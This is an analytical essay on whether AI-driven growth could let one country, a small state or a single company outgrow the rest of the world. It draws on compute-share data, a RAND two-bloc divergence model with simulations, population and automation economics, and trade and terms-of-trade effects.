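Recent growth doesn't fit the rule well either. According to World Bank data that Latham-Proença cites, output per person grew by about 5.3% a year in China between 2016 and 2024 and by 1.9% in the United States, although China's economy was smaller at market exchange rates and much poorer per person. Davidson would reply that the rule applies only after AGI. That may be right, but then the evidence for the rule comes from models rather than from comparisons of actual countries.

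In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The Council collects estimates for AI that replaces only part of human labour, which would raise the level of GDP by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Even if the United States gained the full 45% and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 26% to about 34%. For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 paper by Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% a year, but it treats AGI as outside the scope of its analysis. The prospect of one country outgrowing the rest of the world therefore depends almost entirely on a case that the Council does not analyse.

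The American lead is far larger in AI than in output. The Council puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. For 2025, *US vs China*, a web page that draws on Stanford's AI Index, gives $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures overstate the gap in total spending because much of China's spending comes from the state. The Council quotes an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Adding that to the private figure lowers the ratio to about four to one, before counting any American public spending.

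Computing power may matter more than investment, because it limits how many AI workers a country can run. The Council reports that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Counting those chips could raise China's share somewhat, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about a third of China's total.

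If AI workers came to do most of the world's work, a country's share of output might move towards its share of computing power, and the United States' 72% would be well past half. But the world's stock of AI computing power is growing extremely fast. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, one year's sales exceed all earlier sales combined, so today's shares would persist only if the United States kept buying most of the new chips. It doesn't make most of them itself, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. China's own production is not yet a serious alternative, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power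 as Nvidia in 2026.

The American lead in AI models is short. *US vs China* puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models in early 2026 at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The Council cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. A one-year lead at 30% growth would raise the American share of world output from 26% to only 31%. To gain much more, the United States would have to be years ahead in using AI across its economy, through more chips, robots and power plants, even if its rivals had models nearly as good.

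## What does a formal model of two competing blocs find?

Sytsma's RAND report on decisive economic advantage examines when one bloc's temporary lead over another shrinks and when it keeps growing. The model tracks the ratio between the blocs' incomes per person rather than how fast either bloc grows, so a wide gap could result from rapid growth in the leading bloc or stagnation in the other.

### Four gaps and three equations

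The blocs can differ in technology (how good their AI and production methods are), deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does), hardware (the chips, data centres and power available to run AI) and capital (all other machines and buildings). The gap in each is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

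The income gap, Δy, combines the gaps in capital (Δk), technology (Δx) and deployment (Δz):

Δy = 0.3 × Δk + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz)

Three equations give the yearly change in the technology, deployment and hardware gaps:

Change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × Δz

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The τ term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, Δh. In that case, hardware limits how much AI the leader can run, and Δh replaces Δz in the technology equation and the income formula. The letters λ and β have different meanings here than in the earlier research equation.

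| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Growth (if positive) or decay (if negative) of the technology gap, in proportion to its size | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Decay of the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Decay of the hardware gap as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
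| μ | How strongly an income lead feeds investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| η | How many people's work one AI agent does (used in measuring deployment) | 1 to 16 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

Sytsma bases the range for λz on the spread of smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% adoption in about four years, and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from the share of world output that went into cloud computing in 2025 to mobilisation on a wartime scale. There is no evidence for β or ρ, so their ranges extend from no effect to a very strong one.

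### When a lead keeps growing

Suppose the temporary head starts have ended and nothing else affects technology. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years as the follower learns and copies. If λx is positive, the gap grows by itself, as it might if better AI helped the leader develop still better AI. Because the gap is measured as a logarithm, the leader's technology multiplies very quickly relative to the follower's. At a λx of 0.5, a twofold lead becomes fourfold in about 17 months, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold after a little over four years.

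A lead can also grow when λx is negative, because better AI increases deployment, and wider deployment produces experience that improves the AI. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Suppose hardware is plentiful, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.3. A technology gap of 1 adds 0.3 a year to the deployment gap, which loses a fifth of its size each year, so the deployment gap settles at 1.5. That adds 0.45 a year to the technology gap, more than the 0.2 a year it loses, so the technology gap grows. If β and ρ were both 0.1, the deployment gap would settle at 0.5 and add only 0.05 a year, so the lead would fade. In general, the loop widens the gap when βρ, the product of the two effects, is greater than λx × λz, the product of the two rates of decay.

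If hardware is scarce, deployment can't increase freely, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. Once capital has adjusted, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the hardware gap. If μ is 0.1, λh is −0.2, β is 0.5 and λx is −0.14, a technology gap of 1 supports a hardware gap of 1. That hardware gap adds 0.5 a year to the technology gap, far more than the 0.14 that imitation removes. If μ is only 0.01, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of about 0.05, and the lead fades. In general, the lead grows if βμ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). A chip shortage therefore slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford to build as many chips.

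Slow investment in other capital delays these processes but doesn't stop them. In the slow version of the model, a bloc that moves ahead in technology gets 70% of the eventual income gap (in logarithms) immediately and the rest as it builds more capital. At 10% depreciation, half of the rest arrives in about ten years. Other capital doesn't appear in the technology or deployment equations, so it can't affect whether those gaps grow when hardware is plentiful. When hardware is scarce, lower income slows investment in it, but the lead still diverges under the same inequality because the other capital eventually arrives and the leader can then spend the extra income on hardware.

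### Four thousand simulated futures

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing the parameters at random from their ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded. In the table, "converged" means feedback in the model eventually closes the gap, and "hundredfold" means the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. Each percentage comes from 500 runs.

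| Head start | Converged, fast capital | Converged, slow capital | Hundredfold, fast capital | Hundredfold, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

If the blocs had equal populations, a leader with 100 times the follower's income per person would produce 99% of their combined output. To reach that lead from parity in 20 years, it would have to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower. The remaining runs, between a sixth and two fifths of the total, also diverged and so count as decisive economic advantages. But in those runs the leader was on average only about 30% richer by year 20.

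A longer head start or faster capital makes a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changes how many runs converge. This is because the balance between feedback and decay in the equations doesn't depend on the size of the initial lead.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. The other 82 got there without it, 80 mainly through reinvestment in hardware and two through the development flywheel. The flywheel's condition, that βρ exceeds λx × λz, holds in about 86% of the draws where λx is negative, but the flywheel is rarely the sole cause because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. According to Sytsma's own summary of the report, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

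These frequencies depend heavily on the range for λx. All values between −0.30 and 0.50 are equally likely, so 62.5% of draws are positive. Runs with a positive λx must diverge whatever the other parameters are, because no other term in the technology equation can narrow the gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were of this kind, and roughly 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and about 5% reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who accepted the other ranges but gave self-reinforcement (a positive λx) a one-in-five chance should expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of runs rather than 51%.

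The simulations support Sytsma's claim that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions" only if a positive λx is unexceptional. In Sytsma's checks, the results barely change with different values for capital's share of income or its depreciation rate, or with a fiftyfold threshold, but all of these checks use the same range for λx.

The upper end of that range, 0.50, is based on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That paper estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and that AI able to do all the research might shorten this to a month or two. Sytsma assumes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy, and assumes the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after imitation. This gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If the leader kept only a tenth of the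 gain, the upper end would be about 0.2 and only 40% of draws would be positive.

The conversion also equates two different quantities. The 0.53 measures how far the leader pulls ahead each year, whereas λx measures how much the gap grows per unit of existing gap. They are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. A one-off speed-up would let the leader pull ahead at a steady rate, but for the lead to grow faster as it gets larger, progress must keep accelerating even as new ideas get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds, from limited data, that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent this acceleration, though a shortage of computing power still might.

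Even accelerating progress wouldn't make λx positive if the follower could copy quickly enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower in frontier AI, with diffusion closing about a tenth of the capability gap every month. That is over four times the fastest decay that Sytsma allows for technology. However, Gan's rate fits an illustrative scenario rather than measured data, and copying a model is easier than rebuilding an economy around it. The decay rate may also change over time. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) observes that the cost of reproducing a frontier capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it.

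The inequalities don't depend on how often the simulation satisfies them. They show that a lead can last without self-improving AI if the leader reinvests enough in hardware and using the AI improves the AI enough. They also give a reason to watch how quickly the gaps in technology and hardware are changing, since a six-month lead could be the start of either path.

### Could the follower stop it?

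Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested two policies the follower could adopt when the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and limits how fast the leader can add hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

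| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it weakens several links. In the earlier example, hardware added 0.5 a year to the technology gap and imitation removed 0.14. Strong denial cuts β and μ by 30% and speeds up the decay of both gaps. Hardware then adds about 0.15 a year while imitation removes 0.20, so the lead shrinks. However, the 92.8% success rate comes from only about 80 runs.

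The poor results against self-reinforcing technology depend partly on the effect sizes Sytsma chose for the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn a positive λx negative only if λx was below 0.06, which is true of 12% of the positive values in the range. Medium denial could do this for 8% and weak denial for 4%. The success rates of 11.5%, 6.2% and 3.0% are close to these figures, although a policy can also succeed by delaying the hundredfold gap past year 20. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would succeed much more often, but the model doesn't show whether any real policy could achieve that.

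Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower starts early, roughly twice as often as when it waits for a fivefold gap. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker in the other runs, where strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial at the fivefold gap triples the success rate.

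The policies also cost the follower nothing in the model. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person could restrict the leader's hardware only if it controlled something that the leader couldn't easily replace, and the model includes no such thing.

### Does catch-up get stronger with distance?

Taken literally, the equations allow implausibly large gaps. If λx is 0.5, a twofold lead in technology would become a ratio with more than 6,000 digits after 20 years. In a footnote, Sytsma suggests an extension in which catch-up gets stronger as the gap widens. Fewer situations would then lead to divergence, and leads that grow without limit in the current model would level off at a "very large, but finite" gap.

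The size of the final gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap widens. Suppose λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.02 for each unit of the technology gap. If no other feedback operates, the gap stops growing at 5, which is a lead of about 150 to one. If λx falls by 0.05 per unit instead, the gap stops at 2, a lead of about seven to one. The follower would be permanently poorer in both cases, but only in the first would one bloc come close to outgrowing the other. The simulations don't include this effect, so they can't show how many of the hundredfold gaps would remain if it were included.

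Historical evidence is less favourable to the follower than the footnote is. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared two equations for catch-up using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. In one, the boost to a follower's growth keeps increasing as it falls further behind, so it eventually grows as fast as the leader and the ratio between them settles. In the other, the boost has a ceiling, perhaps because very distant technologies are hard to adopt, and a country can fall behind indefinitely if the leader innovates fast enough. The equation with a ceiling fit the data better. It implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity, and 22 of them did fall further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the schooling threshold.

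Most countries therefore avoided permanent divergence when the leader was growing at ordinary rates. A ceiling on how much copying can add to a follower's growth would matter far more after AGI. If copying could add at most 5 percentage points a year, a follower could keep up with a leader whose technology improved by 2% a year but would fall far behind one whose technology improved by 30%. AI might also raise the ceiling by making copying faster, but we can't learn whether it would from data covering 1960 to 1995.

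### Human work, a single good and no trade

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so AI can make up for any shortage of workers. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and concludes that imperfect substitution would change when the blocs diverge but would not necessarily stop them from diverging. As AI spreads, the economy comes to resemble the perfect-substitution case. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 between human and AI work, for example, 10% more AI work raises effective labour by about 5% when people and AI contribute equally, and by about 9% when AI contributes 100 times as much as people.

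But this happens only when the elasticity is above one. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for tasks is about 0.3. If that figure applied here, 10% more AI work would add about 5% when the contributions were equal and almost nothing when AI contributed 100 times as much. A lead in deployment would then soon stop making the leader richer.

A lead in technology would still make a bloc richer, because the model has only one good and better technology makes all work, human or AI, more productive. Once capital has adjusted, tenfold better technology makes a bloc ten times as rich. In a real economy, tenfold better software might do little for house building or nursing. The assumption that better technology improves all work matters a great deal, because nearly all the hundredfold gaps between the blocs involve self-reinforcing technology.

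The blocs also don't trade goods or services with each other. Sytsma notes that if the leader exported AI-intensive products, both blocs might benefit, but the follower might have less reason to develop its own. Trade could therefore narrow the income gap but preserve the technology gap. The model can't separate these effects, because it combines every form of imitation into a few decay rates. It has no third countries that could supply the follower or ally with it, and no raw materials that either bloc could withhold.

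## Would a country's population still limit its output?

Sytsma's model compares incomes per person, so it leaves out how many people live in each bloc. If a country of 10 million were 100 times richer per person than a country of one billion, the two would produce the same amount. Population adds to a country's economic size because people do most of the work and some of them invent things. Their wages are also a large part of what a government can tax, and their spending repays the firms that develop new products. If machines could do the work and the inventing, a small population would be much less of a handicap than it is now.

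### Workers and inventors

At a given level of technology, twice as many workers with twice as much capital produce about twice the output. Adding inventors can raise output more than proportionally, because any number of people can use the same idea. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, points out that a million workers need a million computers, but one new idea can make all the workers more productive. A larger population has more inventors, so it should also be richer per person.

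Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this idea on estimates of world population going back a million years. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed that, for most of history, better technology increased the population rather than income per person. Population should then grow faster the larger it gets, as it did until recently. It grew by about 0.06% a year around the year 1, when there were 170 million people, and by 2% a year in the 1960s, when there were over three billion. Davidson uses the same formula for output, with GDP in place of population.

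Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, the Old World, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then mainland Australia. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions ranking in order of size would be one in 120. This suggests that size mattered, but the regions also differed in climate and soil. And when Kremer fitted the model to the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas.

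Countries in contact with each other don't have to rely on their own inventors alone. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, and Kremer attributes this to Belgium's greater ability to use other countries' inventions. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) concludes that a country's long-run living standards depend on the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas. A small country therefore loses little by having few inventors, as long as it can learn from the rest of the world. If it tried to pull ahead in isolation, it would be closer to Tasmania's position, unless machines did its research.

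### Machines in the workforce

Suppose that one machine worker does the work of e people. A country with N human workers and M machine workers then has effective labour of

N + e × M

While there are few machines, this is close to N, and population limits output. Once e × M is far larger than N, adding people makes almost no difference.

If output per head is the same, a country of 10 million people has an economy 1/34 the size of that of a country of 340 million, about the population of the United States. If half of each population works, the smaller country has 5 million workers and the larger has 170 million. To match the larger country's human workforce, the smaller one would need 165 million machines that each did one person's work, or 33 for every human worker.

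At $20,000 each, those machines would cost $3.3 trillion. If its output per head matched America's, the country would produce about $935 billion a year. Spending a quarter of that on machines would buy them all in about 14 years, or sooner if the country reinvested what the machines earned. If each machine used 500 watts on average, the country would also need about 80 gigawatts of extra electricity, roughly the output of 80 large nuclear reactors. It would need land for the machines and tools for them to use. Saving, energy and land would limit its output more than its population would.

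Under full automation, population doesn't affect the growth rate. If both countries save the same share of output and have equally productive machines, the larger country's economy stays 34 times the size of the smaller one's. The smaller country begins with less capital because fewer people built it, so it needs a head start to catch up.

A factor of 34 is about five doublings. The table shows how long a head start that requires at different growth rates for the leader. The table assumes that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% a year and that the small country starts with American output per head, which gives it about 0.8% of world output.

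| Leader's growth | United States reaches half of world output | Country of 10 million reaches half | Country of 10 million reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 4.5 years | 21 years | 41 years |
| Doubling every year | 1.6 years | 7.3 years | 14 years |
| Doubling every three months | 5 months | 21 months | 3.5 years |
| Doubling every month | 1.5 months | 7 months | 14 months |

At 30% growth a year, the country would need more than 16 years to make up for its small size, longer than it could plausibly keep any technological lead. If its output doubled every month, it would need less than six months.

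### Could a small state outgrow the world?

In reply to Davidson, Kokotajlo has argued that even a small nation could easily outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start in an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough, and one of months might be. The argument also requires that nobody attacks the country or cuts off its trade.

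Kokotajlo's example is Israel, which has about 10 million people. In the first version of the example, Israel was six months ahead in AI but had only 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. Kokotajlo dropped that version because the United States would probably catch up quickly. In the second, Israel has superintelligent AI and the United States needs six months to build it. Israel sells software, drugs and films to the whole world, buys minerals with the proceeds, and converts its factories to make robots. By the time American factories are producing their first robots, Israel's robots are several generations ahead.

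Davidson's essay assumes that the leading AI country would be the United States or China. This fits his argument that a country must produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow a world of trading partners. A country starting at 0.8% would need about seven doublings to reach that share, compared with one and a half for the United States.

Davidson replied to the Israel example that an Israeli AI company would have many more foreign customers than Israeli ones. Unless the company merged with the state and kept its AI at home, most of the new factories would be built abroad. In that case, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company could do so by itself.

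A small state would also start without most of the physical capital an automated economy needs. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output. At the same ratio, the country of 10 million would have $3.7 trillion, less than 1% of the total. Chips are even more concentrated, since the United States and China have together received about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022. Land is a limit too. Israel covers about 22,000 square kilometres and the United States more than 400 times as much, so on solar power alone the United States could eventually run hundreds of times as many machines. Nuclear fusion, which Kokotajlo expects such a state to build, would ease the shortage of energy but not of space.

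Kokotajlo accepts that a small state would eventually have to turn its lead into territory or resources in space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up. This makes his scenario less peaceful than Davidson's. The scenario also depends on growth far above the explosive threshold, because even if the small country's output doubled every year, it would need a lead of more than seven years to reach half of world output.

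### A single company

In the most extreme case of high output from few people, a company with a few thousand employees would outgrow the world. Davidson thinks this is conceivable but unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before its rivals did and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Since AI would eventually do nearly all cognitive work, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour.

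The company would still need factories and robots. Even if it spent $1 trillion a year, it could never buy enough of the $400 trillion of physical capital that others own, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson "generously" supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2^9), more than the rest of the world has.

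The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. With a doubling every three months, the company would end up with $8 trillion. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He originally bet against monthly doubling for that reason. He later added that the scenario is more plausible because the relevant technology is what exists at the end of the intelligence explosion, when AI would be much better at designing robots.

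The deadline matters because rivals who get equally good AI while they still own most of the world's capital can build more machines than the company can, and will probably learn more from building them. But the company might not need the full $400 trillion. Offices and roads count towards that total but do little to help build robots, so a company with much less capital, but of the right kind, might already be growing faster than everyone else.

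In some ways a company is better placed than a country to outgrow the world. A country's firms compete to sell technology abroad, whereas a company can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But the company would have to operate under some government's laws, and Davidson expects that government to have strong national security reasons to step in. The company's output would also count towards the GDP of the countries where it had factories. If most of the factories were in one country, a successful company would make that country outgrow the world too, whatever its population.

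### What people would still add

All of this assumes that machines can do every task, or nearly every task. Jones and Tonetti show that if some tasks always need people, long-run output becomes proportional to the number of workers again, however many machines there are. Their examples of tasks that might stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten.

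Their formula for the gains from automation shows how much this would hurt a small country. With their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy multiplies output by 3.6, less than two doublings. The country of 10 million needs five doublings to match the country of 340 million, even if the larger country automates nothing. It would therefore have to automate all but about 0.03% of its economy, measured by each task's present share of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, it could leave about 3% unautomated. With either elasticity, a small country couldn't overtake a much larger one until its automation was almost complete.

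Population growth could matter as well. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. They summarise the strength of the feedback from automation in a number, Φ. If Φ is below one, income per person eventually grows at a rate of

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. When they fit the model to American private business, Φ is 0.95, so population growth of 1% a year eventually produces income growth of 19%, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. With no population growth, long-run income growth is zero. Fitted to the computer industry, Φ is about two, and growth becomes explosive even if the population never grows.

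Growth stops depending on population only once the feedback is strong enough. Many rich countries can't count on population growth of 1% a year. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses, fertility is 1.8 children per woman in the United States and 1.7 in China, below the two or slightly more needed to keep a population steady. He calculates that if population shrank by 1% a year and technology initially improved by 1% a year, income per person would level off 60–90% above its present level. Jones mentions AI as one possible way to avoid this.

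People may also want some services from other people even when machines do them better. Jones gives the example of chess, which is more popular than ever although a phone can now beat the world's best player. Some of these services don't need a large population at home, since a small country can broadcast chess matches to the whole world, but others, such as child care, have to be provided in person.

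Consumers are easier to replace. A large home market makes it worthwhile to develop new products, and 10 million people would each have to spend 34 times as much to buy as much as 340 million. But the small country could sell abroad, or its firms could buy the extra machines and use them to make more. Tax revenue could be harder to replace. Around two thirds of American GDP goes to workers, and if a country's people earned little of its income, its government would have to tax the owners of the machines, some of whom might live abroad.

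Some evidence suggests that a shortage of workers encourages automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared countries between 1993 and 2014 and found that ageing explained about 35% of the variation in how fast they adopted industrial robots. In 2014 there were 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers in the United States, 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robots per worker between the two countries would have been about half as large. Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results when they predicted ageing from past birth rates, which makes it less likely that the link arose because robots affected migration and, through it, the age of the workforce.

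Ageing countries automated industry more because they were short of middle-aged and younger workers, who do most manual production work. They did not adopt more of other technologies, such as computers. The size of a country's population and how slowly it was growing did not explain the effect, so the study gives no reason to expect small countries to automate first. Even South Korea had only about one robot for every 50 industrial workers, whereas the country of 10 million would need 33 machines for every human worker.

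## Would trade let the rest of the world keep up?

Most of the comparisons so far treat the leader and its followers as separate economies, but in practice they trade. Followers could pool their resources, buy the leader's products as they get cheaper, and sell it parts and materials that it can't make. They might therefore keep up even if their AI never matches the leader's.

### Why the leader might need half of world output

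Davidson's essay for Forethought first applies its growth equation to countries that don't trade, so each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. But if two countries trade extensively, each can buy the inputs for its growth from the other, and Davidson argues that their combined output then determines how fast they grow. An American economy with 25% of world output couldn't outgrow the rest of the world without trade, because the other 75% could form a trading bloc that would start out growing three times as fast. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, which would let it stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them.

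This example assumes that every country gets the necessary AI at the same time. A leader that automated earlier could pass 50% of world output before the others began. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, but the American share would reach 73% if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 25:75 to 200:75. That would take about nine years if American output grew 30% a year and everyone else's grew 3%, so the US would reach that share only if the other countries started almost a decade late.

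Davidson's threshold also depends on the rest of the world acting as one bloc. Read literally, the equation implies that the largest bloc grows fastest, even if it has much less than half of world output. If the rest of the world split into China, with 17%, and three other blocs with 19% each, an American economy with 26% would eventually far outgrow them all, though it would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach 99%. But the other countries wouldn't all have to unite to keep up. China and partners with another 10% of world output would together be slightly larger than the United States and could outgrow it.

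Many of the countries in Davidson's 75% are American allies, so a bloc of everyone except the United States seems unlikely. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks they might jointly outgrow authoritarian countries. But the United States would not outgrow the world by itself unless it also outgrew its allies. It produces at most about half of the group's output, so if that share stayed the same, it would end up with at most about half of the world's.

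Blocs may also be hard to hold together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Any 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could keep a bloc together. He also thinks a single country has an advantage because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. An alliance of followers would have no such government. Its members would also be tempted to trade with the leader, which has the best AI to sell, and a leader with 26% of world output would need partners with only about another 24% to reach half.

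Even a loyal alliance might grow more slowly than a single country of the same size, because tariffs, distance and duplicated research would waste some of its resources. Suppose only 60% of its output counted towards its growth. A leader with 40% of world output would then grow faster than an alliance with the other 60%, because the alliance's effective share would be only 36% (0.6 × 60%). The leader would need 50% of world output only if the rest of the world were both united and well organised.

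### When a country's exports become abundant

A leader that produced most of the world's goods might still not earn most of the world's income, because prices fall when a product becomes abundant. Suppose each country makes its own distinctive good and buyers everywhere choose among them. If one country's good becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, buyers take about σ% more of it relative to the others, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between countries' goods. To sell G times as much as before, relative to other countries, the leader has to let its relative price fall to G^(−1/σ) of its old level. Its relative income is quantity times price, so it rises by a factor of

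G × G^(−1/σ) = G^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose the leader has 26% of world income and its output rises a hundredfold while everyone else's stays the same. If σ is 2, the price of its goods falls to a tenth of what it was, so its income rises only tenfold relative to everyone else's. The ratio of its income to theirs goes from 26:74 to 260:74, which gives the leader 78% of world income. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

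| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in the relative price of the leader's goods | Leader's share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | none | 97% |
| 4 | 68% | 92% |
| 2 | 90% | 78% |
| 1 | 99% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.3% |

At an elasticity of one, the leader gets no richer relative to the rest of the world. The price of its exports falls as fast as the quantity rises, so people abroad can consume more as well as people at home. Britain's terms of trade also worsened as its cotton industry expanded, though by far less than this.

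At 0.5, the leader ends up poorer than it began. Bhagwati named this outcome in *Immiserizing Growth* (1958). It occurs when the loss from worse terms of trade exceeds the gain from higher output. He had in mind a developing country that expands its traditional exports when foreign demand for them is weak. *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) compares this with Paul Samuelson's case, in which a trading partner's policy does similar harm to a growing industrial country.

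A leader could avoid the worst of this by selling less. When σ is below one, exporting less earns more money, so a single AI company, or a government that taxed exports, would limit exports. Competing companies would not, because each would gain by undercutting the others. The 0.3% in the table therefore applies to a leader that let its firms compete freely abroad in a product with few substitutes.

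### Can falling prices stop a leader from pulling away?

Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, built a theory of world growth on this effect. In their basic model, each country's output is proportional to its capital, as it is under full automation. Without trade, countries with more saving or better technology would grow faster forever. With trade, a country that accumulates capital quickly has to accept lower prices for its exports, which lowers the return on its capital, so its people invest less. Meanwhile, its demand for imports raises the return on capital elsewhere, so other countries invest more. In the long run, every country grows at the same rate, and differences in saving or technology determine only how rich each is compared with the others. Even a small amount of trade is enough, provided countries make different products and σ is above one.

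The theory would explain why income differences between countries changed little between 1960 and 1990, even though some countries were over 30 times as rich as others. Acemoglu and Ventura also looked for the price effect directly and found that, among countries with similar technology and other long-run characteristics, growing one percentage point faster went with terms of trade that worsened by 0.6 points. In the formula above, this implies a σ of about 1.7 if the growth figures measure the volume of output, or about 2.7 if they measure its value at traded prices. The leader in the example would end up with 69% of world income in the first case and 86% in the second, well short of 99% but far above its starting share. However, these estimates come from the growth of ordinary economies and may not hold for a hundredfold rise in output.

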